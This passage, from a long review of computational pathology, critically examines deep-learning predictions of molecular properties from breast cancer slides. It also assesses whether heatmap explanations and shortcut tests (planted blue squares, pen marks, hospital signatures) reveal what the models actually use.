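| Proteins | 565 | 190 | 19 | 0.65 | 42% |
| Mutations | not given | 23 | 4 | 0.66 | not given |

DNA methylation is a chemical modification of DNA that can affect gene activity. In the first three rows, "predictable" means statistically significant with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.60, which is a low threshold because random guessing scores 0.50. For proteins and mutations, every statistically significant result counts as predictable.

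The last column comes from a second check, in which the researchers shuffled the molecular values among patients and repeated the experiment. Its limits are cautious because they allow for the possibility that no feature is truly predictable. The reported limit for gene expression implies that about 1.6% of shuffled genes reached 0.60, compared with 34% of real ones. This is good evidence that the activity of many genes leaves some trace in the tissue.

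The evidence for proteins is much weaker. The main test was designed to limit false discoveries to about 5%, or one of the 19 proteins. The shuffled data put the upper limit on false discoveries at 42% for proteins with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.60, and 29% for those with at least 0.62. The two checks clearly give different results for proteins, although the preprint describes them as equivalent.

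Of the mutations, the model best predicted those in *CDH1*, the gene for E-cadherin, a protein in the junctions between cells. *CDH1* mutations are more common in lobular cancer, which looks different from ductal cancer, and Binder and colleagues reasonably take this result as support for the method. But a model could also predict the mutation indirectly, by recognising lobular cancer. Its map would then show the growth pattern of lobular cancer, whether or not the individual tumour had the mutation.

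The researchers also found that features linked to cancer in gene databases tended to be easier to predict. For gene expression, the correlations exceeded 0.79. However, they first sorted the genes into 20 groups, which averages out much of the variation between single genes. They also picked the cancer-related categories from the 500 with the strongest correlations, out of 17,264. The pattern is plausible, and *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Assess Hormonal Status From Tissue Microarrays* found something similar, but correlations of this size are weak evidence about any particular gene.

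### Hormone receptors, HER2 and survival

The models predicted hormone receptor status with a balanced accuracy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.73. For ER alone, the figures were 0.65 and 0.74. For clinical HER2 status, the balanced accuracy was 0.55, which did not differ significantly from chance.

Yet the HER2 protein was among the 19 that the models could predict. The two results may be compatible because the tasks used different labels. Clinical status has a fixed cutoff, whereas the protein model could use whichever of several thresholds worked best.

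Binder and colleagues concluded from the HER2 result that molecular properties differ in how much they affect the tissue. But a prediction can also fail because of a weak model or too few patients, and later models have done better. Polit, Bahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, report AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.97 for ER, 0.81 to 0.88 for PR and, in most studies, 0.70 to 0.90 for HER2. The 2018 figures are therefore out of date as a measure of how well these markers can be predicted from a slide.

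Predicting a typical gene's expression is still difficult, even with far more data. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (Park, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model developed on 8,742 patients to infer the expression of 14,773 genes. In an outside collection of ten cancer types, the median correlation between inferred and measured expression averaged only 0.20.

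Binder and colleagues also divided patients into two groups by predicted survival. The groups' mean survival times were 41.4 and 47.1 months, and the difference between their survival curves was highly significant. In three hormone-receptor-positive tumours, the survival map marked lymphocytes as evidence for shorter survival. The researchers note that this fits their clinical findings in luminal cancers. But in the later model that Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested, adding lymphocyte-rich tissue lowered the predicted risk. The 2018 survival model learned from only 94 patients, so its maps can suggest a hypothesis about lymphocytes but are weak evidence for it.

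### The best of nine thresholds

Most genes and proteins have no accepted cutoff between "high" and "low", so Binder and colleagues tried nine for each, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the patients' values in steps of ten, and reported the one with the best result. They tuned the classifier without using the test patients, but chose the cutoff by how well the classifier performed on those patients, so the reported accuracies are probably too high.

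The main significance test does not correct for this choice. Its p-value is

*p* = exp(−8*q*(1 − *q*)*n*(*B* − 0.5)²)

where *n* is the number of patients, *q* is the share of them below the threshold and *B* is the balanced accuracy. With 563 patients and a balanced accuracy of 0.60, *p* is about 0.00001 at the median and 0.017 at the 10th percentile. The researchers corrected for the number of genes but not for the nine thresholds. A simple, strict correction multiplies both values by nine, giving 0.0001 and 0.16. The result at the median would still be convincing, while the one at the 10th percentile would not.

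There are reasons not to dismiss the findings as a whole. The formula is conservative in another respect, because it ignores how much individual predictions vary. The shuffled experiment, which also used thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile, supports most of the gene-expression results. The selection matters more for a single protein that barely passed the test.

The threshold is also the reference value for a map's colours, and it could be the 10th percentile for one protein and the 90th for another.

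### Over 95% accuracy for a small group

The published abstract reports accuracies of over 95% for subgroups of patients. The preprint explains how this is possible with a balanced accuracy of 0.64. An SVM usually makes fewer mistakes when its output is far from zero, so one can accept only high-scoring predictions and leave the other patients unclassified.

| Prediction | Minimum score | Patients above it | Accuracy |
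|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone receptor positive | 0.78 | 130 | 90% |
| Hormone receptor positive | 1.30 | 44 | 98% |
| ER-positive | 0.84 | 110 | 90% |
| ER-positive | 1.08 | 67 | 96% |

According to the main text, the two hormone receptor groups make up 37% and 13% of the patients, which implies a total of about 350 rather than 565. At the stricter cutoff, a laboratory would still have to test the other 87%.

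The 98% is 43 correct predictions out of 44. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to nearly 100%. The preprint does not report testing these cutoffs on new patients.

Most breast cancers have hormone receptors, so calling every tumour positive would give an accuracy of roughly 75% to 80%. An accuracy of 90% is a real improvement on that, but a smaller one than if the two classes were equally common. Accuracy in a group where every prediction is "positive" also doesn't measure how well the model recognises receptor-negative tumours.

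Other researchers soon covered a larger share of patients. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Assess Hormonal Status From Tissue Microarrays* (2019) reports ER predictions about as accurate as IHC for at least half of the patients.

### A HER2 map that highlights connective tissue

Binder and colleagues used separate models to locate cancer cells, lymphocytes and stroma, the connective tissue in and around a tumour. For each of the 190 proteins and the copy number of each of 409 genes, they then tested whether the molecular map tended to highlight one of these tissues. Of these 599 features, 131 had a statistically significant association with at least one tissue. The average correlations were modest, from −0.30 to 0.27.

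The maps for the HER2 protein and for extra copies of its gene were both associated with stroma, but in HER2-positive breast cancer both are found in the cancer cells. If the association is real, the maps highlight tissue that accompanies HER2, perhaps because tumours with a lot of the protein tend to have a particular kind of stroma. A doctor who read the protein map as a virtual HER2 stain would look for the protein in the wrong tissue.

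The researchers made maps for all 190 proteins, although only 19 were predictable with statistical significance. A map can faithfully show which textures a classifier used even if the classifier has learned nothing reliable about the protein. An association between such a map and lymphocytes would then be evidence about the classifier but not about the protein's biology.

### Staining nine tumours

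To test the maps against real protein locations, Binder and colleagues randomly selected nine tumours from routine diagnosis and stained three for E-cadherin, three for the tumour suppressor p53 and three for the DNA repair protein MSH2. They used one section of each tumour for the H&E slide and the next for the protein stain. Consecutive sections look similar, but tissue structures shift slightly between them, so the researchers could not compare the two images pixel by pixel.

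They used the quadrat test instead, a method from geography. It divides an image into squares, here a tenth of the image's width, and sorts them by whether they contain only the tissue type, only the molecular signal, both or neither. A chi-squared test then checks whether tissue and signal occur together more or less often than expected by chance. The associations were significant in every predicted and every stained image the preprint reports.

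The researchers also calculated a co-localisation ratio, which compares the number of squares where tissue and signal coincide with the number where they don't.

| Image | Ratio in the stain | Ratio in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| p53, low | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| p53, high | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| MSH2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| E-cadherin, low | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| E-cadherin, high | 3.0 | 3.6 |

In all five pairs, both ratios are on the same side of 1. The stained and predicted ratios also rank the images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.8. But with only five pairs, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in 15. The preprint attributes part of the difference for p53 and MSH2 to blurring, since the predicted signal spreads beyond the individual nuclei that the stain marks.

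The agreement is about regions and tissue types, so the signal can be in different places in the two images. Suppose 40 of 100 squares contain cancer, and the stain marks 20 of them while the map highlights the other 20. Both images have the same counts, ratio and p-value, although they share no marked squares.

Similar ratios may also reflect the amount of protein more than its location. If the model correctly predicts that a tumour has little E-cadherin, most of the map will show no signal, and few squares will contain both cancer and signal, wherever the signal is. This could explain why the low and high E-cadherin images match so well. It does not explain p53, for which the ratio is high in the "low" image and close to zero in the "high" one. The preprint gives no reason for this reversal.

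A stronger test would have compared each molecular map with a map of the cancer cells. If the cancer map matched the p53 stain equally well, the molecular map would have given no extra information about p53. The staining results are encouraging for a first attempt, but they cannot establish that the maps locate proteins within a tumour.

### Shapes with a known answer

Binder and colleagues also tested the method on artificial images, where they could decide what determined the label. Each image contained about 15 circles, ellipses and squares. Each ellipse added 0.6 to an invented molecular score, each circle added 0.3 and squares added nothing. They then added noise, labelled the images in the upper half of scores "high" and trained the same kind of classifier.

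With 100 training images, the balanced accuracy was 0.75. With 1,500, it was 0.82, or 0.90 when measured against labels without the noise. Even the maps from the smallest training set mostly highlighted circles and ellipses. Of the 1,436 test squares that contained one of these shapes, 99% had a molecular signal, compared with 21% of the 2,164 squares that did not.

This shows that the method can locate the right objects from a single label per image, at least when those objects determine the label. The researchers concluded that maps can be informative even if the model's accuracy is fairly low. But the lowest accuracy they tested was 0.75, while none of the protein models exceeded 0.65.

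The experiment also left out the difficulty that the HER2 map illustrates. In the artificial images, the "molecule" was located in the same shapes that determined the score. A harder test would have included a shape that contributed nothing to the score but usually appeared alongside ellipses. The classifier could have used that shape to predict the label, and a faithful map would then have highlighted it.

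In the artificial images, most of the evidence for a low score fell on the empty background, because the relevant shapes were absent there. Similarly, a blue area on a tumour map may contain nothing that specifically indicates a low level of the protein.

### The warning about location

Binder and colleagues warned in the preprint that a prediction "does not necessarily indicate where the molecular property is localized itself". In their example, cancer cells produce a protein in response to the surrounding stroma, and the map highlights the stroma. They proposed using the maps to generate hypotheses about links between molecules and tissue, and their results support this use.

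The comparison with fluorescence microscopy encourages a stronger reading of the heatmaps. In fluorescence microscopy, a dye attaches to the molecule itself, whereas the heatmap colours show textures that were more common in tumours with a high bulk value. The press statement for the published article, reproduced in the Bernstein Network's *Making the Role of AI in Medicine Explainable* (2021), goes further than the preprint, quoting Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the senior researchers, as saying that the system can predict "protein expression in specific areas of the tissue". It also says that the heatmaps let doctors assess whether a result is plausible, but a heatmap can look plausible without showing what the model used.

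Spatial transcriptomics later let researchers check locations more directly. According to *Biological insights and novel biomarker discovery through deep learning approaches*, Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each of more than 17,000 genes, compared predicted and measured spatial patterns for 76 of them, and found a significant association for 59. By late 2026, *Predicting Single-Cell Spatial Gene Expression from H&E using Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) had reported gene expression predictions for individual cells.

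## Testing molecular explanations against gene expression and recurrence scores

The 2021 study compared its maps with protein stains, though for only nine tumours. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues say that researchers more commonly ask an expert to look at a heatmap. Two studies from 2026 went further. One compared heatmaps with gene expression measured across the same slides, and the other removed and added tissue to find out what models of recurrence risk depend on.

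### Oestrogen receptor maps read by eye

Naik, Madani and colleagues (2020) trained an attention model, ReceptorNet, that predicted ER status with an AUROC of 0.92 on 671 test patients (*Deep learning-enabled breast cancer hormonal receptor status determination*). To find out which tissue it used, they grouped test slides with similar embeddings and kept the groups in which the model classified almost every slide as ER-positive or almost every slide as ER-negative. They took the 1% of patches with the highest attention weights from each slide in these groups and sorted them into clusters. A breast pathologist on the team then described up to five patches per cluster.

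Patches from the ER-positive groups showed small, uniform nuclei, cancer cells in single file (typical of lobular cancer), cancer still confined to the ducts or lobules, and tumour cells among reactive connective tissue. Patches from the ER-negative groups showed irregular nuclei, few glands and dead tissue with immune cells. The model assigned little attention to fat.

These patterns fit what pathologists know about the receptor. But the procedure treats any highly attended patch from an ER-positive group as evidence for ER-positivity. Attention weights have no sign, so some of those patches may have counted against the prediction.

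Grade and tumour type do not account for all of ReceptorNet's accuracy either. Naik and colleagues also fitted a simple model to the grade and type that pathologists had recorded for each tumour, and its AUROC was 0.809. ReceptorNet must have used other information as well, or measured grade more finely than the three-step scale does. Its AUROC was still 0.865 among grade 3 tumours alone.

In *Interpretable Deep Neural Network to Predict Estrogen Receptor Status from Haematoxylin-Eosin Images*, Seegerer, Binder and colleagues (2020) instead made pixel maps with LRP. They trained their model on 702 TCGA tumours, and its AUROC averaged 0.80, ranging from 0.73 to 0.92 across test sets. Judging the maps by eye, they concluded that connective tissue and cells in single file were evidence for ER-positivity, while lymphocytes, abnormal nuclei and dividing cells were evidence against it. The maps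 of this real model therefore included both features from the earlier invented example, irregular nuclei and lymphocytes.

The colours of these maps are less informative than they look. For the convolutional layers, Seegerer and colleagues used an LRP rule that passes back only positive contributions, and such rules can lose the difference between classes. The red and blue came partly from a separate step, in which the software processed the image in small patches and reversed the sign of the scores in any patch the model called ER-negative. A lymphocyte may therefore be blue only because it lay in such a patch. A second method, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, highlighted similar features, but the software reversed its signs in the same way, so some of the agreement about colour came from that step.

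Seegerer and colleagues doubted that connective tissue was a causal feature. In one of their examples, the model wrongly classified an ER-negative tumour with a lot of connective tissue as ER-positive. They asked for follow-up work to measure how much relevance falls on each type of tissue, and to test whether destroying the highlighted parts of the image changes the prediction.

### A recent example: PD-L1

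Five years later, Da, Yang and colleagues (2025) still interpreted their maps by eye in *Multiple instance learning-based prediction of programmed death-ligand 1 (PD-L1) expression*. PD-L1 is a protein that tumours can use to evade the immune system, and doctors test for it when considering immunotherapy. The best model, a transformer, had an AUROC of 0.833 on 41 test patients and 0.799 on 58 patients from another hospital.

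Da and colleagues saw large nuclei with prominent nucleoli, lymphocytes, and solid or micropapillary growth in the highest-scoring patches. They considered this consistent with earlier research, but the research they cite links such features to a poor prognosis, not specifically to PD-L1. Almost any map that highlighted the most aggressive part of a tumour would have seemed consistent with that research. PD-L1 also occurs on both tumour cells and immune cells, so a map would look reasonable whichever it highlighted.

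Reading the maps this way does not show whether the highlighted patches determined the prediction or whether they contained any PD-L1. Removing the patches would help answer the first question. The team could have checked the second against the PD-L1 stains it already had from the same patients, which had supplied the labels for training and testing.

### Comparing heatmaps with gene expression

In 2022, Couture suggested that spatial transcriptomics might one day supply labels for training models on single patches or cells. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues instead hid the local measurements from the model and used them to test the heatmaps.

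They used four breast cancer slides, each from a different patient and with spatial transcriptomics data aligned to the H&E image. Four slides are far too few to train a slide model, so they divided each slide into regions of at most 10 by 10 patches, called cutouts. For each cutout, they summed a gene's expression over all the patches to get a "pseudo-bulk" value, which imitates a bulk measurement.

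They trained transformer models with the Virchow2 encoder to predict the total from the patches of a cutout. Each slide was the test slide once, with the other three used for training. They then made a heatmap of every cutout on the test slide, joined the heatmaps into a map of the whole slide, and correlated the patch scores with the measured expression.

The two genes were *FASN*, which encodes an enzyme that makes fatty acids, and *ERBB2*, which encodes HER2. Predicted and measured totals had an average correlation of 0.80 for *FASN* and 0.75 for *ERBB2*. The heatmaps varied more:

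| Gene | Slides | Correlation of LRP, integrated gradients and Single with measured expression |
|---|---|---|
| *FASN* | Three | 0.54 to 0.78 |
| *FASN* | One | Moderate for integrated gradients and Single, but not for LRP |
| *ERBB2* | Two | 0.37 to 0.64 |
| *ERBB2* | One | 0.29 to 0.35 |
| *ERBB2* | One | 0.15 to 0.16 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between patches that a straight-line relationship with the map accounts for. At 0.78 the share is 61%, so the map would be a useful guide to where the gene is active. The share falls to 29% at 0.54 and only 2% at 0.15, where the map would be almost no help.

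Attention maps had consistently lower correlations for both genes. On the *FASN* slide shown in the paper, the attention map was noisy and missed the regions of high expression, while the map from Single followed them closely. The model still predicted *FASN* well, so someone who saw only the attention map could have wrongly concluded that the model had learned nothing about where the gene was active.

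This test is much more direct than the 2021 staining experiment because the measurements came from the same tissue as the H&E image, so the researchers could compare the two patch by patch. They call it a proof of concept. They chose the two genes from the 50 most variable ones, partly because a model could predict them well. The results therefore show how heatmaps perform when the model's predictions are good, and predictions for a typical gene are much worse. The researchers also seem to have used the test slide to choose between versions of each model, which would inflate the correlations somewhat.

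### How much of the agreement is local?

Each value covered at most 100 patches, so the cutouts gave the models more information about location than a clinical test would. A model trained on values like these learns which regions of a slide have high totals, even if it learns nothing about the patches within each region.

This matters for the correlations because the researchers calculated them across the whole slide. Suppose one cutout has two patches with expression 10 and 8, and another has two patches with 2 and 0. A map that scores the four patches 8, 10, 0 and 2 gets the order wrong inside both cutouts, but its correlation with the true values is still 0.88 because it scores the first cutout higher than the second.

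Some of the agreement in the real slides was probably local, since the researchers say the *FASN* map from Single captures fine regional differences. Calculating the correlation separately within each cutout would show how much of it was local.

Like the 2021 staining experiment, the published comparison lacks a simple baseline, such as a map of how many cancer cells each patch contains. One could also compare the *FASN* heatmap with the measured expression of *ERBB2*. If the heatmap matched the expression of both genes equally well, it would not be specific to either.

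Such checks are important because researchers have started to use heatmaps as measurements. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. In one, Markey and colleagues used heatmaps to identify tissue features that accompany a gene signature linked to the response to immunotherapy. In the other, Hense and colleagues mapped the activity of molecular pathways in head and neck tumours and found a tissue pattern associated with recurrence. An error in a heatmap may do little harm if the map only illustrates a prediction, but in studies like these it leads to errors in the biological findings.

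Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues propose validating a model on a few slides with spatial transcriptomics, then making heatmaps for large collections where such measurements would cost too much. The plan is sensible, but the variation between only four slides suggests that validation may require dozens of slides and needs to be done separately for each gene.

### MAKO: predicting a recurrence score

A recurrence score combines many genes into one number per tumour, so there is usually no measured map of the score across the tissue to compare with a heatmap. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues instead tested which tissue the models need to make their predictions. Their 2026 benchmark, MAKO, covers models that predict ROR-P, a recurrence score based on PAM50 with an added measure of proliferation.

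The researchers compared 14 encoders, 12 trained on pathology images and two on everyday photographs, and trained attention models on data from 1,339 women in the Carolina Breast Cancer Study. They evaluated the models only on tumours for which doctors would order the recurrence score, which are ER-positive, HER2-negative cancers that have not spread to distant organs. They used cross-validation for the 847 eligible women in the Carolina study and 613 patients from TCGA as an outside test.

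The encoder CONCH best separated high scores from low and medium ones, with an AUROC of 0.809 in the Carolina study and 0.850 in TCGA. The older of the two photograph encoders, ResNet50, reached about 0.745 and 0.77. Models that predicted the exact score transferred less well. H-optimus-0 had the highest correlation in the Carolina study, 0.638, but did worse than ResNet50 in TCGA.

Predicting the score and predicting recurrence are different tasks. Of the 847 women, 107 had a recurrence within ten years. No image model ranked the women significantly worse than the gene test did, but none ranked them significantly better than the ResNet50 model, so the comparison may have been too small to detect real differences. In TCGA, which had 47 recurrences, neither the gene test nor any image model separated patients significantly. The tests below explain predictions of the score and provide little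 direct evidence about why cancers return.

### Removing the tumour and keeping only the tumour

In MAKO, the attention maps mostly highlighted tumour for high-risk predictions and often highlighted connective tissue for low- and medium-risk predictions. On some slides, the attention had no clear focus. Because these patterns were mixed, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used HIPPO, their toolkit for removing and adding patches.

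The researchers expected the models to need the tumour because the genes behind the score reflect the tumour's properties. The laboratory had also taken the RNA from small cores of tumour-rich tissue. No one had mapped the score across the slides, but these facts gave good reason to look for its signal in the tumour.

For each model, they took the slides with a predicted probability of a high score above 0.5 and removed every patch that touched the tumour. The average probability fell significantly for all 14 models. The effect size (Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by a standard deviation) ranged from −1.77 to −0.12. If the standard deviation were 0.2, for example, these values would correspond to average falls of about 0.35 and 0.02.

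Kaczmarzyk and colleagues conclude that the tumour is necessary for high-risk predictions. This is convincing for the models with large effects, but a model with an effect of −0.12 kept most of its confidence when the tumour was removed, even though the change was statistically significant. The tumour outlines may partly explain the small effect. They came from pen marks on the glass slides, which are cruder than the outlines in CAMELYON16, and any tumour outside the marks would not have been removed.

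Some fall is also to be expected because the researchers selected slides with high predictions, and almost any disturbance tends to pull extreme values back towards the average. Removing the same number of patches at random would show how much of the fall this tendency explains. The tendency is unlikely to explain the largest effects, but it could matter for one as small as −0.12.

The reverse test kept only the tumour patches. The average probability did not change significantly for seven models, including those built on UNI and Virchow2. It rose for all but one of the others, so the tissue around the tumour had lowered their predicted risk. The rise was small for most pathology encoders, with *d* below 0.23, but larger for the two photograph encoders, at about 0.65 and 0.72. Models built on photograph encoders seem to have depended more on tissue outside the tumour.

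The average prediction can stay the same even if predictions rose on some slides and fell on others. Still, the two tests together make it unlikely that the better models predict high risk mainly from the tumour's surroundings. The tests don't identify which property of the tumour the models use, because a model that responded to large nuclei and one that responded to a staining difference within the tumour could both pass.

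### The 120 patches that raised predicted risk

To narrow this down, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues searched for tissue that could turn a low-risk prediction into a high-risk one. They used five slides with high scores and five with low ones. At each step, HIPPO's search added one patch from a high-risk slide to a low-risk slide, choosing the patch that raised the predicted score most. It stopped when the prediction reached the high-risk threshold or it had used a quarter of the high-risk slide's patches.

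The search produced 120 patches, about 2 square millimetres of tissue in total. They showed irregular nuclei, dividing cells, dead tissue and invasive growth, with few lymphocytes inside the tumour. When the researchers added the patches to other low- and medium-risk slides, the predicted score rose every time. It also rose with models built on the other pathology encoders, so the effect was not specific to one network.

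The patches raise the models' output, but all of them came from high-risk tumours, and 120 tumour patches drawn at random from the same slides might have raised it nearly as much. Without that comparison, the description of the patches may simply describe high-risk tumours. The features are also close to those that pathologists already use for grading, and dividing cells are an expected finding for a score that includes proliferation.

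The choice of model is another weakness. The search used the H-optimus-0 model that predicts the exact score, which was the best of its kind in the Carolina study but transferred poorly to TCGA, so some of what it responds to may be specific to the Carolina slides. The patches shifted the other models' predictions in the same direction, which is reassuring, but those models were trained on the same slides and scores.

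Kaczmarzyk and colleagues describe the patches only as candidate biomarkers. The next step would be to measure the features in these patches in new patients and test whether they help predict recurrence when grade is already known.

### What agreement and faithfulness mean together

The *FASN* and *ERBB2* correlations measure whether a map matches the expression of these genes. Testing whether the map shows what the model uses requires a different method, such as patch flipping, because a map can pass either test and fail the other.

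| | Matches measured expression | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful map** | The model uses tissue where the gene is active. | The model infers the gene's activity from other tissue. The prediction may be right, but the map doesn't locate the gene. |
| **Unfaithful map** | The map locates the gene, but is no evidence that the model uses that tissue. | The map is no guide to the model or the gene. The model may still be accurate. |

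The attention maps for *FASN* probably belong in the bottom right, because they did poorly even though the model predicted well. The 2021 map that placed HER2 in connective tissue may belong in the top right. The bottom left is the most misleading, because the map appears to have been validated. A method that highlighted crowded nuclei on any slide would match many genes active in cancer cells, and a hospital might take the match as proof that the model had learned the right biology.

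Real maps are rarely all right or all wrong, and partial success on both tests proves less than one might expect. Suppose it were possible to know exactly how much the model relied on each patch. Let *r* be the correlation of the map with this true reliance, and *s* its correlation with gene expression. The correlation between the true reliance and gene expression can then be anything in the range

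*rs* ± √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²))

With *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.6, the range is 0.48 ± 0.48, or 0 to 0.96. The map would be fairly faithful to the model and would match the gene fairly well, yet the model's reliance could be uncorrelated with where the gene is active, because the part of the map that matches the gene could be the part that misrepresents the model.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues measured faithfulness and molecular agreement on different models, so we can't be certain where any single map belongs in the table. Attention was weak in both rankings, but LRP's results were mixed. It was the most faithful method for transformers in patch flipping, yet on one of the *FASN* slides it failed to match the gene's expression, while Single and integrated gradients matched it moderately. LRP may have been wrong on that slide, or it may have correctly shown that the model was using other tissue.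 Patch flipping on that model would help to decide which.

It is therefore safer to choose the heatmap method by patch flipping before comparing its map with the gene's expression. If researchers instead try several methods and keep the one that best matches gene expression, they may discard the map that shows the model relying on the wrong tissue.

Spatial transcriptomics could also test the model without a heatmap. Researchers could run the model once without the tumour patches that have the highest measured *FASN* expression, and once without the same number of tumour patches that have low expression. If the prediction fell much further in the first run, the model would depend on tissue where the gene is active, not just on the amount of tumour.

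## What a convincing heatmap can hide: shortcuts and confounded biomarkers

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, whose HIPPO toolkit tests models by removing and adding patches, also built a deliberate shortcut into a dataset. They placed a blue square, 768 micrometres wide, on every CAMELYON16 slide without a metastasis, as if a pathologist had marked those slides with a blue pen. They then trained an attention model with the UNI encoder to detect metastases. The model could do this using only the presence or absence of the blue square, without using the tumour.

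The model trained with squares had a balanced accuracy of 1.00 on test slides with the same squares. The best UNI model trained without squares had also scored 1.00, so accuracy could not distinguish the two. The attention map did not help distinguish them either, because it highlighted the metastases. But when the researchers removed the metastases, the predictions did not change.

### A cue that is missing from the slide

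The model classified a slide as positive because it contained no blue. A slide with a metastasis has no patch where a heatmap could show this, because the cue is the absence of blue.

A heatmap can highlight a tumour even when the model's output doesn't depend on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a slide has one tumour patch with an attention weight of 0.8 and two normal patches with weights of 0.1 each. The model has learned to treat anything that isn't blue as evidence for a metastasis, so all three patches have evidence of 2, and the output, an average weighted by attention, is also 2. Without the tumour patch, the normal patches get weights of 0.5 each and the output is still 2. Adding a blue patch with evidence of −10 and a weight of 0.9 would lower the output to −8.8. Because every ordinary patch has the same evidence, attention can concentrate on the tumour rather than the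 normal patches without changing the output.

Multiplying each patch's weight by its evidence, as additive MIL and LRP do for a model with a linear head, doesn't correct this map, because the tumour patch still gets 1.6 and the other two get 0.2 each. The Single method, which runs the model on one patch at a time, would give all three the same score. Equal scores describe the model better, but rescaling the colours could exaggerate any tiny differences between them.

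HIPPO's search gave a similar result for a real slide with a metastasis. In the model trained with blue squares, the largest effect of any patch was 0.02, and the effects were spread over the whole slide, with a mean of 0.000094 and a median of 0.000055. In the model trained without squares, the largest effect was 0.09. The mean was 0.00013 but the median was only 0.00000005, so a few patches had nearly all the effect, and these lay inside the tumour outlines. The two models differed in the same way on five other slides.

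These tests show that the model did not rely on the tumour, but they do not identify what it used instead. Researchers would have to look at the tumour-free slides to find the blue square, which a map could highlight as evidence against metastasis. They would miss it if they published maps only of positive cases.

### Marks that heatmaps do find

Heatmaps do better when the cue is present on the slide being explained. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, made pixel maps with LRP for networks that separate tumour from other tissue in small images. They planted one shortcut and examined two other flaws in training data:

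- **A mark on one class.** They replaced a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of every cancer image with a single colour close to that of the stain. It covered 0.06% of the image and was sometimes hardly visible. The network had a test accuracy of 100%, and its maps highlighted the corner.
- **Labels that describe only the centre.** In a set of 2,116 breast cancer images, each label referred to the cell in the middle. The network learned to focus on the middle and sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. Training on randomly shifted crops spread the relevance more evenly and improved the AUROC by 5%.
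- **A missing tissue type.** A melanoma network trained without examples of dead tissue treated much of it as cancer. Its maps showed positive relevance in half of the dead areas that the researchers measured.

This is a good argument for using heatmaps during development. An accuracy test would not reveal the corner mark or the centre bias unless the test images came from a source without the same flaw. A heatmap can reveal either on a single image, without further labels. The maps used an LRP rule that passes back only positive contributions, which can make maps for different classes look alike. But they changed when the researchers corrected the training data, so they depended on what each network had learned.

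The researchers also knew where to look for the shortcut. A shortcut is harder to notice in plausible tissue than as a bright spot in an empty corner. Hägele and colleagues give the example of lymphocytes, which often accompany tumours. If the tumour-free training images rarely contain them, a network may learn to detect lymphocytes and ignore the cancer cells.

Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, tested attention maps by adding text, blur or a red pen line to some patches. They used CAMELYON16 too, but altered the slides *with* metastases, the reverse of the blue-square design. They varied either the share of patches altered on every positive slide or the share of positive slides altered.

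When more patches were altered, the models generally became more accurate on test slides with the same marks, and their attention moved towards those patches. The maps therefore revealed the shortcut, but how clearly they did so depended on the type of mark and how common it was.

The test for success was lenient. For each slide whose prediction changed when the marks were added, Albuquerque and colleagues checked whether the 20% of patches with the most attention contained a higher share of altered patches than the slide as a whole. If half of a slide's patches had a pen line, a map would pass with pen lines on 51% of its top patches, even though nobody looking at it would notice the problem.

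They also tested a real feature, variation in nuclear size. Removing patches with large nuclei from the metastatic slides lowered the AUROC more than removing the same number of random patches, so the feature carried useful information. But they could not use their attention measures in this experiment, and their evidence that attention finds shortcuts comes only from artificial marks.

### Shortcuts that cover the whole slide

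Unlike a pen mark, a difference in staining or scanning affects every patch. Suppose that a model weights three patches equally and that their evidence is 3, 1 and 0. The output is their average, 1.33. Another hospital's stain adds 0.5 to the evidence in each patch, making it 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the output rises to 1.83. If the cutoff for "ER-positive" is 1.5, the prediction changes from negative to positive. Yet the two heatmaps look identical if each is rescaled from 0 to 1, because the values are 1, 0.33 and 0 in both.

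Real stain differences rarely affect a whole slide evenly. Haematoxylin colours nuclei, so a model that responds to a strong haematoxylin stain may respond most where nuclei are crowded, which is often in the tumour. A faithful map would then highlight the tumour, giving a pathologist no reason to object. A pixel map could outline the nuclei, but it would not show whether the model responded to their shape or their shade of blue.

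Methods that identify features can expose some of these shortcuts, as HistoXGAN's images did for stain. A more direct test is to scan the same slide on different scanners and compare the predictions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study that did this. The AUROC remained largely stable, but the predicted probabilities shifted with the scanner, so a fixed cutoff could classify the same tissue differently on two machines.

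### Hospital signatures in TCGA

These differences matter because hospitals also differ in their patients. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined six cancers in TCGA, the public collection behind many of the breast cancer models described so far. Hospitals that had contributed at least 20 breast cancer slides differed significantly in their patients' ER, PR and HER2 status, PAM50 subtype, *TP53* mutations and ancestry, and in the share whose disease progressed within three years. A model that recognises the hospital can therefore predict any of these better than chance without detecting the property itself.

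A network trained by Howard and colleagues could easily identify the hospital from the slide, with an average AUROC of 0.964 to 0.998 depending on the cancer. A network that used clinical information about the patients averaged only 0.623, which suggests that slides differ between hospitals in much more than the mix of patients.

After stain normalisation, which adjusts an image's colours to match a reference, models could still identify the hospital an image came from, with an average AUROC above 0.85 for every method tested. Normalisation made some simple colour statistics, such as the average amount of red, more similar across hospitals, but had little effect on texture, meaning how the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies together. Tissue preparation, scanning and image compression can leave traces that a colour adjustment doesn't remove. Making the textures match as well would risk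 removing information about the tumour.

In a further experiment, the researchers took slides from a single hospital and artificially changed the staining of a chosen group. A network identified this group with an AUROC of 1.00. Even after the most effective normalisation, which converted the images to greyscale, the AUROC was 0.934.

### Keeping each hospital in one fold

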